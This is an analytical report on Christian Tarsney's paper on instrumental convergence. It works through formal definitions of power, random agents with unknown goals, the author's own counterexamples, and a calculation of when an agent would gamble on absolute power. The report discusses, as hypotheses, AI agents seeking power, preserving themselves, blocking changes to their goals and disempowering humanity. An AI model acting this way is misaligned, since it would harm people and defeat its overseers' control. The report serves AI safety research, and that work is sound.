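# Christian Tarsney's "Will artificial agents pursue power by default?"

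## Instrumental convergence and the random agent: what the paper sets out to test

Many researchers who worry about catastrophe from advanced AI expect capable artificial agents to seek power, whatever their goals, because power is useful for nearly everything. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, tests whether this expectation holds when "power" and "nearly everything" are defined exactly. Tarsney finds that it partly does. On some natural definitions, an agent whose goals are entirely unknown is more likely than not to choose the more powerful of two positions. But those definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked, and he proves that no complete ranking could predict such an agent's choices. The theory is more useful when the agent has a realistic chance of absolute or near-absolute power, where absolute power is the ability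 to bring about any outcome with probability 1.

Tarsney, who works on ethics and decision theory at the University of Toronto, gave a talk on the question at a workshop in Austin, Texas, in October 2024 and posted the paper as a preprint on June 2, 2025. His CV dated August 8 listed it as under review (Tarsney 2025). As of December 2026, the paper does not appear to have been revised or published in a journal, so its five propositions stand as first posted. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, cite it as recent work on an issue that "remains under investigation".

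### Why goals might converge

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with its final goals, as when someone buys a ticket to hear a band play. People with very different final goals often share instrumental ones. For example, someone trying to eradicate malaria and someone trying to complete a stamp collection can both use money. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents in general, even those with very different final goals, have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals.

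Tarsney starts from Bostrom's (2012) definition in *The Superintelligent Will*. An instrumental value is convergent if attaining it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many different final goals and circumstances. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this inference from usefulness to behaviour can fail, because an agent may care about several things and refuse to sacrifice the rest for one. Tarsney's formal definitions directly concern what an agent would choose.

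Bostrom wanted the thesis to help predict what intelligent machines will do. If designers can reliably give a machine the goal they intend, they can predict that it will pursue that goal. If engineers copy a machine from a human brain, it may keep the human's motives. If neither is true, convergent instrumental reasons might still give some idea of what the machine will do. They might be a better guide to more intelligent machines, which are more likely to notice what would help them achieve their goals.

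The usual candidates for convergent instrumental goals are self-preservation, resources, information, better reasoning and the preservation of one's own final goals. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips has reason to stay in operation and to stop anyone from rewriting it to want fewer paperclips. Bostrom describes exceptions, such as agents that would alter their own final goals so that others could verify a commitment and trust them in a deal. Power plays little explicit role in that early work, but Tarsney treats it as an umbrella for many if not all of these candidates. Self-preservation fits because an agent that survives has at least some power to pursue its goals, which it would lose if it were destroyed.

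### From power-seeking to catastrophe

The interest of the thesis lies in a larger argument, which Tarsney reconstructs roughly as follows:

1. Power is a convergent instrumental goal, so instrumentally rational agents with most possible final goals have a default tendency to seek it.
2. When agents have a default tendency, it is hard to be very confident, before deploying a new one for the first time, that training has removed it.
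3. An agent with superhuman capabilities that values power instrumentally would pose a catastrophic risk to humanity.

The claim about deployment depends on two further premises. The first is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent agent could in principle care only about counting grains of sand. Bostrom allows some exceptions (a very simple system might be unable to hold very complex goals), and the thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. It therefore establishes only that intelligence alone does not guarantee good values. The second premise is what Tarsney calls alignment difficulty, the claim that it is hard to give an agent the values its makers intend, or at least hard to know before release that they have succeeded. Even together, these premises support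 only the modest conclusion that developers should not be *extremely* confident that a new agent lacks the tendency.

Tarsney gives several possible reasons why a superhuman power-seeker would be catastrophic. Its success might leave humanity disempowered, which could itself count as a catastrophe. It might use its power to achieve final goals that are terrible for people, such as converting the solar system into paperclips. Or it might do harm earlier, by killing or enslaving people if that were the best way to keep them from threatening its power.

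Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides much the same worry into six premises, each conditional on those before it, with a deadline of 2070 and rough probabilities. Some of them address questions that Tarsney's shorter version leaves out: whether it will be feasible to build the relevant kind of agent, whether people will have strong incentives to do so, and whether the resulting grabs for power would together permanently disempower nearly everyone. Carlsmith put the overall chance of such a catastrophe at about 5 percent in 2021 and at more than 10 percent in May 2022. Carlsmith tries to avoid modeling agents as maximizers of a utility function, whereas Tarsney uses such a model because it makes proofs possible. Carlsmith had written that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", and Tarsney uses formal propositions to test how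 far that claim holds.

Tarsney defends only one part of the argument, the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, and defends it only partially. He does not argue for the orthogonality thesis or for the difficulty of alignment, and he says he is unsure whether alignment will be hard.

Even this one claim lacked a satisfactory general proof. Earlier theorems, most of them from reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from numerical rewards), assumed a particular form of reward or kind of environment, which limits how widely they apply across goals and situations. Two sceptical philosophers, Gallow in *Instrumental Divergence* and Thorstad in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, had judged the existing support for convergent power-seeking inadequate, though neither claimed to have made a full case that the thesis is false.

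### Decision trees and lotteries

To avoid assumptions about rewards or environments, Tarsney works with decision trees. An outcome is one of the finitely many ways a decision problem can end, and the paper assumes that there are at least three. The tree maps the routes to them. At a choice node the agent picks the branch. At a chance node a random event settles it, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in an outcome. Here is a small tree with three outcomes, A, B and C:

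```
first choice
 ├─ stay ───────────────────────────── B
 └─ go ── chance event
           ├─ probability 1/2 ──────── A
           └─ probability 1/2 ── second choice
                                  ├─── B
                                  └─── C
```

A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice node, and it may involve randomising. Once the agent settles on a strategy, the tree fixes how probable each outcome is. Such an assignment of probabilities to the outcomes is a lottery. Without randomising, the agent can choose from three:

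| Strategy | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Go, and pick B at the second choice | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Go, and pick C at the second choice | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Randomising adds every mixture of these. An agent that tosses a fair coin between staying and going for C gets A with probability 1/4, B with 1/2 and C with 1/4. Altogether, the tree offers every lottery in which A has a probability of at most 1/2 and C is no more probable than A. Tarsney's definitions of power all compare sets of this kind to determine, in different senses, which position gives the agent the wider range of lotteries.

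The agent's choice from the range depends on its utility function, which gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1 for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome. Suppose an agent values A at 1, B at 0.6 and C at 0. Staying has an expected utility of 0.6, going for B has 0.8 and going for C has 0.5, so the agent goes, and picks B if the second choice comes up. The mixtures cannot do better, because their expected utilities are averages of these three figures.

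Tarsney assumes throughout that agents maximize expected utility. This restricts how an agent pursues its final goals but not what those goals are, and whether advanced AI systems will behave this way is disputed. The assumption also simplifies the analysis considerably. At the first node above, the agent is in effect choosing between two smaller trees, one that begins after "stay" and one that begins after "go". It values each at the expected utility of the best lottery available there and chooses the one with the higher value. A subtree's value does not depend on the alternatives to it, the larger tree around it or the agent's past choices. The agent therefore has a single fixed ranking of the positions it might be in, and Tarsney can represent its instrumental goals by that ranking.

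### An agent with unknown goals

The claim that power serves "most" final goals requires a way to measure what counts as most. Tarsney imagines an agent with a randomly drawn utility function and asks how likely it is to choose one position over another. The random draw represents an observer's ignorance of the agent's goals, and it must meet three conditions.

The probability distribution behind the draw must be *symmetric*, meaning that a utility function stays equally likely when its values are reassigned among the outcomes. An observer who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect it to prefer A to C than C to A. The utility function that gives A, B and C the values 1, 0.6 and 0 must therefore be exactly as likely as the one that gives them 0, 0.6 and 1. These two functions lead to different behaviour in the tree above. The agent that likes A best goes, as already computed,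 while the agent that likes C best stays, because going for C would bring it only 0.5.

The distribution must also be *regular*, which means roughly that it rules out no utility function in advance. More precisely, each utility function over *n* outcomes can be represented as a point in an *n*-dimensional cube whose sides run from 0 to 1, and every region of the cube with positive volume must have positive probability. An observer who gave such a region zero probability would be claiming some knowledge of the agent's goals.

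Finally, the distribution must be *almost surely non-uniform*, meaning that there is zero probability that the agent values all outcomes equally. Tarsney's reason for this condition has more to do with the paper's subject, which is agents, than with ignorance. A system indifferent between all outcomes has in effect no final goals, and it does not seem to him to be a genuine agent. The condition is compatible with regularity because the utility functions that value every outcome equally form a single line through the cube and so take up none of its volume.

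A *random agent* is an expected utility maximizer whose utility function comes from such a distribution. If two options tie, it picks between them with equal probability. The agent is also certain that its utilities will not change and that it will keep maximizing expected utility at later choices.

Tarsney adds no further conditions to the definition because he thinks ignorance justifies none. The definition does not make all utility functions equally likely or the value of one outcome independent of the value of another. Some of the distributions it allows nearly always produce agents that value one outcome highly and care little about the rest, while others nearly always produce agents that are content with almost anything. A theorem about random agents has to hold for all of these distributions, which makes such theorems informative but rather hard to obtain. The paper does not argue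 that the goals of real AI systems resemble a draw from any of these distributions.

### Three strengths of convergence

Convergence can be a property of any ranking of decision trees, whether by power or something else. Suppose a random agent has two actions, each leading to a different tree, and one tree ranks above the other.

- The ranking is *weakly convergent* if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked tree as the lower-ranked one.
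- It is *strictly convergent* if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked tree.
- It is *absolutely convergent* if the agent chooses the higher-ranked tree with probability 1.

In each case the condition must hold for every pair of trees that the ranking orders and for every admissible distribution. Strict convergence comes closest to the informal idea that most final goals favour the same thing, but it is a weak condition. A ranking that random agents followed 50.1 percent of the time would satisfy it, and Bostrom seems to mean considerably more than that when he writes about what agents are "likely" to pursue.

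The choice between staying and going shows how to establish such a result without knowing the distribution. Staying secures B. Going is worth the average of A's utility and the utility of B or C, whichever the agent values more. The agent can rank the three outcomes in six orders, which symmetry makes equally likely (ties complicate the counting but do not change the result). It stays in the two orders with B at the top and goes in the two with B at the bottom. It also goes if it ranks A first, B second and C third, because going then gives it an even chance of A and B. If it ranks C first, B second and A third, going gives it an even chance of its best and worst outcomes, so it goes only if it values B at less than the midpoint between them.

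The probability of going therefore lies between 3/6 and 4/6 under any symmetric distribution. Regularity puts the probability strictly above one half, because it guarantees that some agents with the order C, B, A value B below the midpoint. If the three utilities are independent and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability is 7/12, or about 58 percent. A ranking that put the position after "go" above the position after "stay", and compared no other trees, would thus be strictly convergent, but not absolutely convergent, because every agent that likes B best prefers to stay.

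## Four definitions of power and whether random agents would choose them

Tarsney gives four precise definitions of what it means for one position to offer a wider range of lotteries than another. For each, he states a proposition about how likely a random agent is to choose the more powerful position. The two simpler propositions are true, while the two more ambitious ones are false as stated but become true with a restriction on the definitions.

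In the examples below, the outcomes are 1, 2 and 3. The letters A, B and C named outcomes in the earlier tree, but here they name lotteries. Each lottery is written as a list of three probabilities, so A = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives outcome 1 a probability of 0.6. Each lottery is a point in a large triangle whose corners are the lotteries that give one outcome for certain. The lotteries available at a position form a region of this triangle. The agent has finitely many unmixed strategies and can mix them, so the region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and includes its boundary.

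### Inclusion and interiority

Inclusion is the simplest definition. One position has at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery the other offers, and strictly more if it also offers at least one other lottery. Let C be the lottery (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). A position that offers A, C and their mixtures has strictly more power in this sense than a position that offers only A.

Proposition 1 holds that inclusion is weakly convergent and that strict inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent. The weak part is immediate, because the larger set contains every lottery in the smaller one. For the strict part, Tarsney has to show that some agents gain from the extra lotteries. Because the smaller set is convex and includes its boundary, a straight line (a hyperplane, if there are more outcomes) can separate it from any lottery found only in the larger set. That line corresponds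 to a utility function on which the outside lottery has higher expected utility than everything in the smaller set. If it is higher by some margin, changing each utility by less than half the margin cannot reverse the preference, so similar utility functions also favor the outside lottery. These functions fill a region of positive volume, so regularity gives them positive probability. No agent prefers the smaller set, and indifferent agents choose at random, so a random agent chooses the larger set more than half the time.

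In the example, an agent that values outcome 2 above outcome 1 wants C and chooses the larger set. An agent with the opposite preference wants A, can get it from either set, and tosses a coin. If ties between outcomes have zero probability, a random agent chooses the larger set with probability 3/4.

Interiority removes the coin-tossing by requiring every lottery in the smaller set to lie inside the larger set and away from its boundary, so that the larger set extends beyond the smaller in every direction. For example, the smaller set could be a triangle centred on A, with corners (0.64, 0.28, 0.08), (0.58, 0.34, 0.08) and (0.58, 0.28, 0.14). Moving from A to a corner adds 0.04 to the probability of one outcome and takes 0.02 from each of the others.

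According to Proposition 2, interiority is absolutely convergent. Unless the agent values all outcomes equally, it can improve on its favourite lottery in the smaller set by choosing a neighbouring lottery in the larger set that shifts a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The proof assumes only that the agent is almost surely not indifferent between all outcomes. It does not use symmetry or regularity, so the result would still hold for an observer who knew a good deal about the agent's goals.

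### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney argues that these two definitions cover several goals that others have proposed as convergent, including survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery over outcomes left. Suppose the agent could have obtained the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Then survival is superior by inclusion, and usually by interiority too, unless that lottery happens to lie exactly on the boundary of what the agent could achieve alive. This supposition is an idealisation, because if outcomes include whether the agent still exists, no surviving agent can reproduce the lottery it would have faced if destroyed.

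Free information also enlarges the set. Suppose a coin has landed out of sight, and the agent must guess which side is up, with outcome 1 if it is right and outcome 2 if it is wrong. Either guess gives the lottery (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the agent looks first, it can guarantee outcome 1, guarantee outcome 2 or get any mixture of the two. It can still get the original lottery by ignoring what it saw. The same is true for any set of actions, because an agent that takes the same action whatever it learns gets the lottery it would have had without learning anything. This is close to Good's theorem (1966), which says that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility.

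The argument relies on chance events with fixed probabilities. Gallow describes a case without them, in which an agent that wants only paperclips gives up 90 of them to avoid learning what a predictor foresaw. The predictor has already given the agent 100 paperclips if and only if it foresaw that the agent would later hand over one more. If the agent learns the prediction, it will keep that last paperclip, so it can expect to have received nothing. If it stays ignorant, it will hand the paperclip over and can expect to end up 9 ahead. This assumes a decision theory on which the agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the predictor did. The probability of the prediction then varies with the agent's later choice, which Tarsney's decision trees do not allow.

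Having more resources, such as money, energy or computing power, might make an agent more effective at whatever it tries, which is roughly what interiority requires. Tarsney calls the connection between resources and interiority more tenuous, because it assumes that the resource helps with every possible end.

### Are the results true by definition?

Gallow warned that some definitions of power make its instrumental value "tautological" and therefore uninteresting. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, then it is useful by definition. Costless birthday candles are useful in the same sense, but that is no reason to expect advanced AI to hoard candles. Gallow was criticizing a definition that refers to the agent's own ends, which inclusion and interiority do not. Tarsney still concedes that his first two propositions are elementary, but he gives two reasons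 why they are interesting.

One defence is that they imply something about the risks agents will take for power. Suppose an agent can either accept a weaker position or take a gamble that usually leads to a stronger one but sometimes to an outcome it dislikes. If the stronger position is superior by interiority, any agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes will gamble when the risk is small enough. If it is superior only by inclusion, some agents will gamble and others will not, but none would take a risk to get the weaker position instead.

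With the small triangle, an agent can move from A to the corner that favours its best outcome, which gains it at least 2 percent of the difference in utility between its best and worst outcomes. Every agent that is not indifferent would therefore accept a 2 percent chance of its worst outcome to have the triangle instead of A. Not every such agent would accept a risk to have birthday candles, so this reply seems to me to have some force.

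The other defence is that the propositions support the more specific claims about survival, information and resources. How well they do so depends on the idealisations behind them. Tarsney says that real agents will rarely if ever face options that inclusion or interiority can rank, since most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Gallow makes the related point that large menus can take effort to deliberate over or provoke resentment. Once the outcomes include those effects, the larger menu no longer contains the smaller one. Tarsney compares his results to Good's theorem, which is informative even though information is almost never literally free.

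Thorstad makes a different objection to an earlier formal definition, on which an agent has more power when it can expect to achieve its goals better. He argues that it is no surprise that agents would seek power in this sense, and that an agent could do so in order to benefit humanity or save the whales. Tarsney's replies don't answer this objection, because they address whether agents want power and what they would give up for it, not whether they would take it from people.

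But calling something power does not guarantee that agents will favour it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) give an example in which the option with more power, by their own measure, has only a 1/3 probability of being the better one. Tarsney's remaining definitions have similar problems.

### Relabelling the outcomes

We can't use inclusion to compare a position that offers only A with one that offers only C. But an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals has no reason to think that a 0.6 chance of outcome 1 gives the agent more or less power than a 0.6 chance of outcome 2. Tarsney therefore proposes that relabelling the outcomes should not change how much power a position confers.

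Under permuted inclusion, one position has at least as much power as another if some relabelling of the outcomes turns every lottery the second offers into one the first offers. The first has strictly more power if it also offers lotteries that this relabelling doesn't produce. Exchanging outcomes 1 and 2 turns A into C, so a position that offers only A has the same power as one that offers only C.

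Proposition 3 states that this relation is weakly but not strictly convergent. For the weak part, Tarsney reasons that symmetry makes each utility function as likely as its relabelled versions, so a random agent is as likely to prefer a set of lotteries to its relabelled copy as the reverse. Adding lotteries to the copy cannot make it less attractive.

To show that strict convergence fails, Tarsney describes a choice between going up and going down. Going up gives a lottery over three outcomes with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down gives a further choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Exchanging outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower two, so going down confers strictly more power. But every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and every agent with the opposite preference goes down. Only agents that would have gone down anyway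 choose the extra lottery, so going up and going down remain equally likely.

Permuted interiority requires the relabelled copy to lie inside the other set without touching its boundary. The small triangle has more power than C in this sense, because swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns C into A, the triangle's centre. According to Proposition 4, permuted interiority is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

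The proof of strict convergence compares the weaker set, its relabelled copy and the stronger set surrounding the copy. If the stronger set also contains the weaker one, the result follows from Proposition 1. Otherwise, some utility functions rank the weaker set above its copy and others do the reverse. As a function of the first kind is gradually blended into one of the second, at some point the blend ranks the two sets equally. Since the stronger set extends beyond the copy in every direction, this blend ranks it strictly above both. So do nearby functions, including some that rank the weaker set slightly above the copy. By regularity, these functions have positive probability. Proposition 3 implies that random agents choosing only between the weaker set and its copy would split equally. The stronger set therefore attracts the half who would choose the copy and some of those who would choose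 the weaker set.

The appendix's example against absolute convergence uses a line segment, which has no interior. Using the small triangle instead fixes this. An agent that cares only about outcome 2 prefers C, which gives it a 0.6 chance of that outcome, to the triangle, which gives it at most a 0.34 chance.

| Definition | When one position has more power than another | Convergence claimed | Assumption the proof uses |
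|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion (Proposition 1) | It offers all the other's lotteries, and more | Strict | Regularity |
| Interiority (Proposition 2) | Its set contains the other's, with room to spare in every direction | Absolute | Non-uniformity |
| Permuted inclusion (Proposition 3) | Inclusion holds after some relabelling of the other's outcomes | Weak | Symmetry |
| Permuted interiority (Proposition 4) | Interiority holds after some relabelling of the other's outcomes | Strict | Symmetry and regularity |

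### A counterexample to Propositions 3 and 4

Symmetry does not support everything Tarsney concludes from it. The arithmetic below, like that for the small triangle above, is this report's, not Tarsney's. Let B be (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). B is a relabelling of A that moves outcome 1's probability to outcome 3, outcome 2's to outcome 1, and outcome 3's to outcome 2. Permuted inclusion therefore ranks A and B equal, and weak convergence requires a random agent to choose them equally often.

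Now suppose the agent values one outcome at 0 and the other two at 1, and each of the three is equally likely to be the worthless one. The expected utility of a lottery is then the probability that it avoids the worthless outcome.

| Bad outcome | A | B | Best lottery in the small triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.92 |

B beats A in two cases out of three. This distribution is symmetric but not regular, since it rules out nearly every utility function. It becomes regular if we draw from it 99 percent of the time and otherwise draw each utility independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. This mixture meets all three of Tarsney's conditions, and the agent still prefers B to A with at least 66 percent probability. Proposition 3's claim of weak convergence is therefore false as stated.

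Proposition 4 fails for the same reason. The small triangle has A in its interior, and A is a relabelling of B, so permuted interiority ranks the triangle strictly above B. But B is still the better option when outcome 1 or outcome 2 is the bad one, because the triangle extends too little around A to make up the difference.

The bias can instead favor A. If the agent values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0, it prefers A to B in two cases out of three. There is no bias when the three utilities are independent and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This is consistent with Gallow's finding that a random agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts if the distribution of desires is independent and symmetric about a common average. The counterexample needs a skewed distribution, which Tarsney's definition of a random agent allows.

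The problem is that applying the same relabelling to the agent's utilities turns a preference for B over A into a preference for a third lottery, (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), over B, rather than a preference for A over B. Symmetry guarantees that agents are as likely to prefer B to A as they are to prefer the third lottery to B, but it leaves open how often they prefer B to A. With one bad outcome, B usually beats A, the third lottery usually beats B, and A usually beats the third lottery, as in Condorcet's voting paradox, where majorities prefer each of three candidates to the next in a circle.

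### Allowing only swaps

A swap is a relabelling that exchanges outcomes in pairs, possibly leaving some unchanged, so applying it twice restores the original labels. If only swaps count, Tarsney's argument works for both propositions. For any utility function that favours a set over its swapped copy, exchanging the values of the paired outcomes gives a twin that favours the copy by the same margin. Symmetry makes the twins equally likely, and the rest of his reasoning then follows. His own example of going up or down involves a swap, so it still shows that permuted inclusion is not strictly convergent.

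Turner and colleagues had already imposed this restriction, counting one set as containing a copy of another only if a swap produces the copy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) keeps this condition when extending the approach to lotteries over outcomes, a setting close to Tarsney's. Tarsney cites both papers but allows any relabelling.

The repaired relation is not transitive. It ranks A equal to C, because they differ by a swap of outcomes 1 and 2, and C equal to B, because they differ by a swap of outcomes 2 and 3. A random agent is indeed equally likely to choose either member of each pair. But no swap turns A into B, and a random agent may choose B about twice as often as A. Adding the missing comparisons would bring back the original mistake, because a series of swaps can produce any relabelling.

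Turner and colleagues note a similar limit in their own work. Each of their pairwise comparisons holds for most distributions, but the distributions that support one comparison need not support the next. Turner and Tadepalli prove only what they call "limited transitivity", which lets someone combine a comparison that holds for most goals with comparisons that hold for all goals. An observer in Tarsney's setting can likewise combine a swap with inclusion. If a position contains a swapped copy of another, so does any larger position that includes it. The observer can't combine two swaps this way, so predicting a choice between two positions requires comparing them directly.

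## Incomplete rankings and absolute power: when the theory predicts behaviour

All four definitions of power leave many pairs of positions unranked, and allowing only swaps leaves even more unranked. Tarsney proves in Proposition 5 that no ranking that compares every pair of positions is even weakly convergent, whether it ranks them by power or by anything else. A better definition therefore cannot fill all the gaps by giving every position a number such that agents with unknown goals tend to choose the higher one.

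### Two positions that no ranking can order

The proof needs only one awkward pair of positions, here called E (for eliminate) and R (for raise). With three outcomes, they work as follows:

- At E, the agent removes one outcome of its choice and gets each of the other two with probability 1/2.
- At R, the agent picks one outcome to have probability 3/5, and the other two get 1/5 each.

We can compare an agent that finds one of three outcomes worthless and the other two perfect with an agent that finds one perfect and the other two worthless.

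| Agent | Expected utility at E | Expected utility at R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad outcome (utilities 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 4/5 | E |
| One good outcome (utilities 1, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 | R |

The first agent uses E to get rid of the bad outcome entirely, which R cannot do. The second agent wants as much probability as possible on a single outcome, and R offers more than E does.

Suppose 99 percent of agents have one bad outcome and the rest have independent uniform utilities, as in the counterexample to Proposition 3. A random agent then chooses E more than 99 percent of the time. If the 99 percent instead have one good outcome, a random agent chooses R more than 99 percent of the time. A complete ranking must place one of E and R at least as high as the other, so either way one of these two distributions violates weak convergence.

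Adding outcomes changes the margins but not whether E or R has the higher expected utility for each agent. With ten outcomes, Tarsney's general recipe gives the agent with one bad outcome an expected utility of 1 at E and 11/12 at R. The agent with one good outcome gets 1/9 at E and 1/4 at R.

The mistake in Propositions 3 and 4 does not affect this proof, because the proof involves no relabelling. One could also prove the same result with lotteries A and B from the counterexample to those propositions, since agents with one bad outcome usually prefer B and agents with one good outcome usually prefer A. Tarsney's pair of lotteries is more striking because almost all agents in each population share the same preference.

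### Why an average measure of power fails

One natural candidate for a complete measure is the agent's average power over all events, where an event is any set of outcomes, such as "outcome 1 or outcome 2". The agent's power over an event is the highest probability that the agent can give it. Tarsney says that this measure corresponds at least roughly to the intuitive notion of power.

Three outcomes make eight events, including the empty one, which always has probability 0, and the event containing all three outcomes, which always has probability 1.

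| Type of event | Number of events | Highest probability at E | Highest probability at R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outcomes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One outcome | 3 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| Two outcomes | 3 | 1 | 4/5 |
| All three outcomes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average over all eight** | | **0.6875** | **0.65** |

E has the higher score, but the agent with one good outcome picks R because it cares only about one-outcome events, where R is better. The agent with one bad outcome cares only about two-outcome events. The measure weights both types of event equally, and no other fixed weights would suit both agents.

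Most agents fall somewhere between these two. If an agent values its best outcome at 1, its worst at 0 and the middle one at *m*, E is worth (1 + *m*)/2 and R is worth (3 + *m*)/5. The agent therefore chooses E if *m* is above 1/3 or, on any other scale, if the value of its middle outcome is more than a third of the way from the worst to the best. To predict the choice, an observer needs to know how often that happens, which symmetry and regularity leave almost completely open.

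If we make the stronger assumption that the three utilities are independent and uniform, the middle one is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two, so a random agent chooses E with probability 2/3. Tarsney points out that this assumption would let us calculate the probability of any choice.

Even when the distribution is known, there may be no score that predicts choices. When nearly all agents have one bad outcome, the three lotteries in the earlier counterexample beat one another in a cycle, so no assignment of numbers can match the results. Turner and colleagues give a different reason why agents can be less likely to choose the option with more power by their measure. The measure reflects the mean value that agents can obtain from a position, while the chance that a position is the best option is more like a median. A position can have a high mean because it is worth a great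 deal to a minority of agents.

### Easy to please and hard to please

Tarsney interprets Proposition 5 as showing that agents with different kinds of goals want different kinds of power, which are hard to compare. An "easy to please" agent finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible, so it mainly wants protection against a few disasters. A "hard to please" agent finds most outcomes nearly worthless and wants to make the few good ones more likely. The two agents in the proof are extreme versions of these.

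An agent may also value most outcomes about equally, with a few outliers, in which case it will want control over the outliers in particular. If its utilities instead cluster near 0 and near 1, it will mainly want to ensure it gets an outcome from the upper cluster, and won't care much which one. None of these agents needs to value power for its own sake or be less rational than the others.

So a definition of power that doesn't refer to goals either leaves some positions unranked, or ranks them all and fails to predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Tarsney says this holds for any notion of power that comes purely from first principles or conceptual analysis. Avoiding both problems requires information about how a particular class of agents gets its goals.

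Proposition 5 establishes only that predictions must fail for some pairs, not that they usually fail. Tarsney does not estimate how common such pairs are among the choices that AI systems will face. Inclusion and interiority still support predictions wherever they apply.

### Absolute and near-absolute power

Absolute power can be compared with every other position, even though the ranking of positions is incomplete. An agent with absolute power can obtain every possible lottery, so no expected utility maximizer, whether easy or hard to please, can do better in any other position. When positions are ranked by inclusion, absolute power is strictly above every position that offers only some of these lotteries.

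Interiority ranks absolute power above a position only if the agent can't rule out any outcome for certain in that position. At R, every outcome keeps a probability of at least 1/5, so any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers absolute power to R. At E, the agent can rule out an outcome for certain, so Interiority doesn't rank absolute power above E. The agent with one bad outcome already gets an expected utility of 1 there and would gain nothing from absolute power.

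Tarsney accepts that absolute power is very unlikely in practice. It may even be impossible, if outcomes are described in enough detail or if a rational agent can never be certain about the world. He therefore extends the argument to near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. He appeals to continuity, since a small change in the available lotteries only slightly changes how much a position is worth to an agent and how likely a random agent is to choose it.

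The part about worth is correct. An agent that can give any outcome a probability of 99 percent loses at most 1 percent of the difference in utility between its best and worst outcomes. But the part about probability needs a further assumption, that exact ties have zero probability. Suppose a population chooses between E and absolute power, and 99 percent of agents have one bad outcome while the rest have independent uniform utilities. For those with one bad outcome, E is as good as absolute power, so they toss a coin, and slightly more than half of the population chooses absolute power. If absolute power is replaced with 99 percent control, each of the other two outcomes keeps a probability of 0.5 percent. This is nearly as good as absolute power for the agents with one bad outcome, but it is slightly worse than E, so they all choose E and the share choosing power falls below 1 percent.

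Tarsney expects absolute or near-absolute power to tempt most expected utility maximizers unless their prospects are already very good without it or seeking it has very large downsides. If future AI agents have superhuman abilities that give them a good chance of gaining such power, he argues, the gaps in the rankings may not matter much.

He contrasts this with a world of many rivals, much like the present human one, where even the most powerful people cannot aspire to anything like absolute power. Pursuing power there is usually risky and closes off attractive options such as a quiet, carefree private life. In such a world, instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what AI agents will do.

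### A gamble on absolute power

Tarsney writes that the most interesting probabilities to calculate would be those for an agent that has only a limited chance of success and faces severe consequences if it fails. He leaves this to future research. Below is a simple calculation, not in his paper, of how likely success must be for such an agent to pursue power.

Suppose there are very many possible outcomes. An agent can play safe and keep a free choice among *k* of them, or it can take a gamble that gives it absolute power with probability *q* and its worst outcome otherwise. If utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best outcome is worth almost 1 and the worst almost 0, so the gamble is worth about *q*. Playing safe is worth the highest of the *k* utilities. The agent gambles if all *k* fall below *q*, which has probability *q*^*k*.

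| Chance of success (*q*) | Gambles if *k* = 2 | Gambles if *k* = 10 | Gambles if *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 0.9 | 81% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 90% | 37% |

With ten safe outcomes to choose from, an agent almost never takes a gamble that gives it an even chance of absolute power. It becomes more likely than not to gamble only when its chance of success exceeds about 93 percent. With a hundred safe outcomes, the threshold is about 99.3 percent. Thus an agent that already has a fair amount of freedom needs to be very confident of success before it gambles, even though absolute power is the best possible position.

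How often an agent gambles also depends on how bad failure is. If failure brought a randomly chosen outcome instead of the worst one, an agent with ten safe outcomes would gamble about 6 percent of the time at *q* = 0.5 and 60 percent of the time at *q* = 0.9.

These figures depend on the uniform distribution, and other distributions can give very different answers. An agent with a single good outcome nearly always gambles, even if its chance of success is only 1 percent, because the outcome it wants is almost certainly not among the *k* it can have safely. By contrast, an agent with a single bad outcome never gambles when *k* is at least 2, even if its chance of success is 99.9 percent, because at least one of its safe outcomes is already the best it could get.

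This is consistent with the earlier result about taking small risks for a position that is superior by interiority. The safe option here guarantees an outcome, so interiority does not rank absolute power above it. Suppose instead that the agent that has only one bad outcome would, after playing safe, face a 5 percent chance of that outcome whatever it did. It would then gamble once its chance of success exceeded 95 percent.

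So when success is uncertain, the prediction still depends on the distribution of goals. This is true even when success is nearly certain, although most agents with uniform utilities then gamble.

### When takeover is easy

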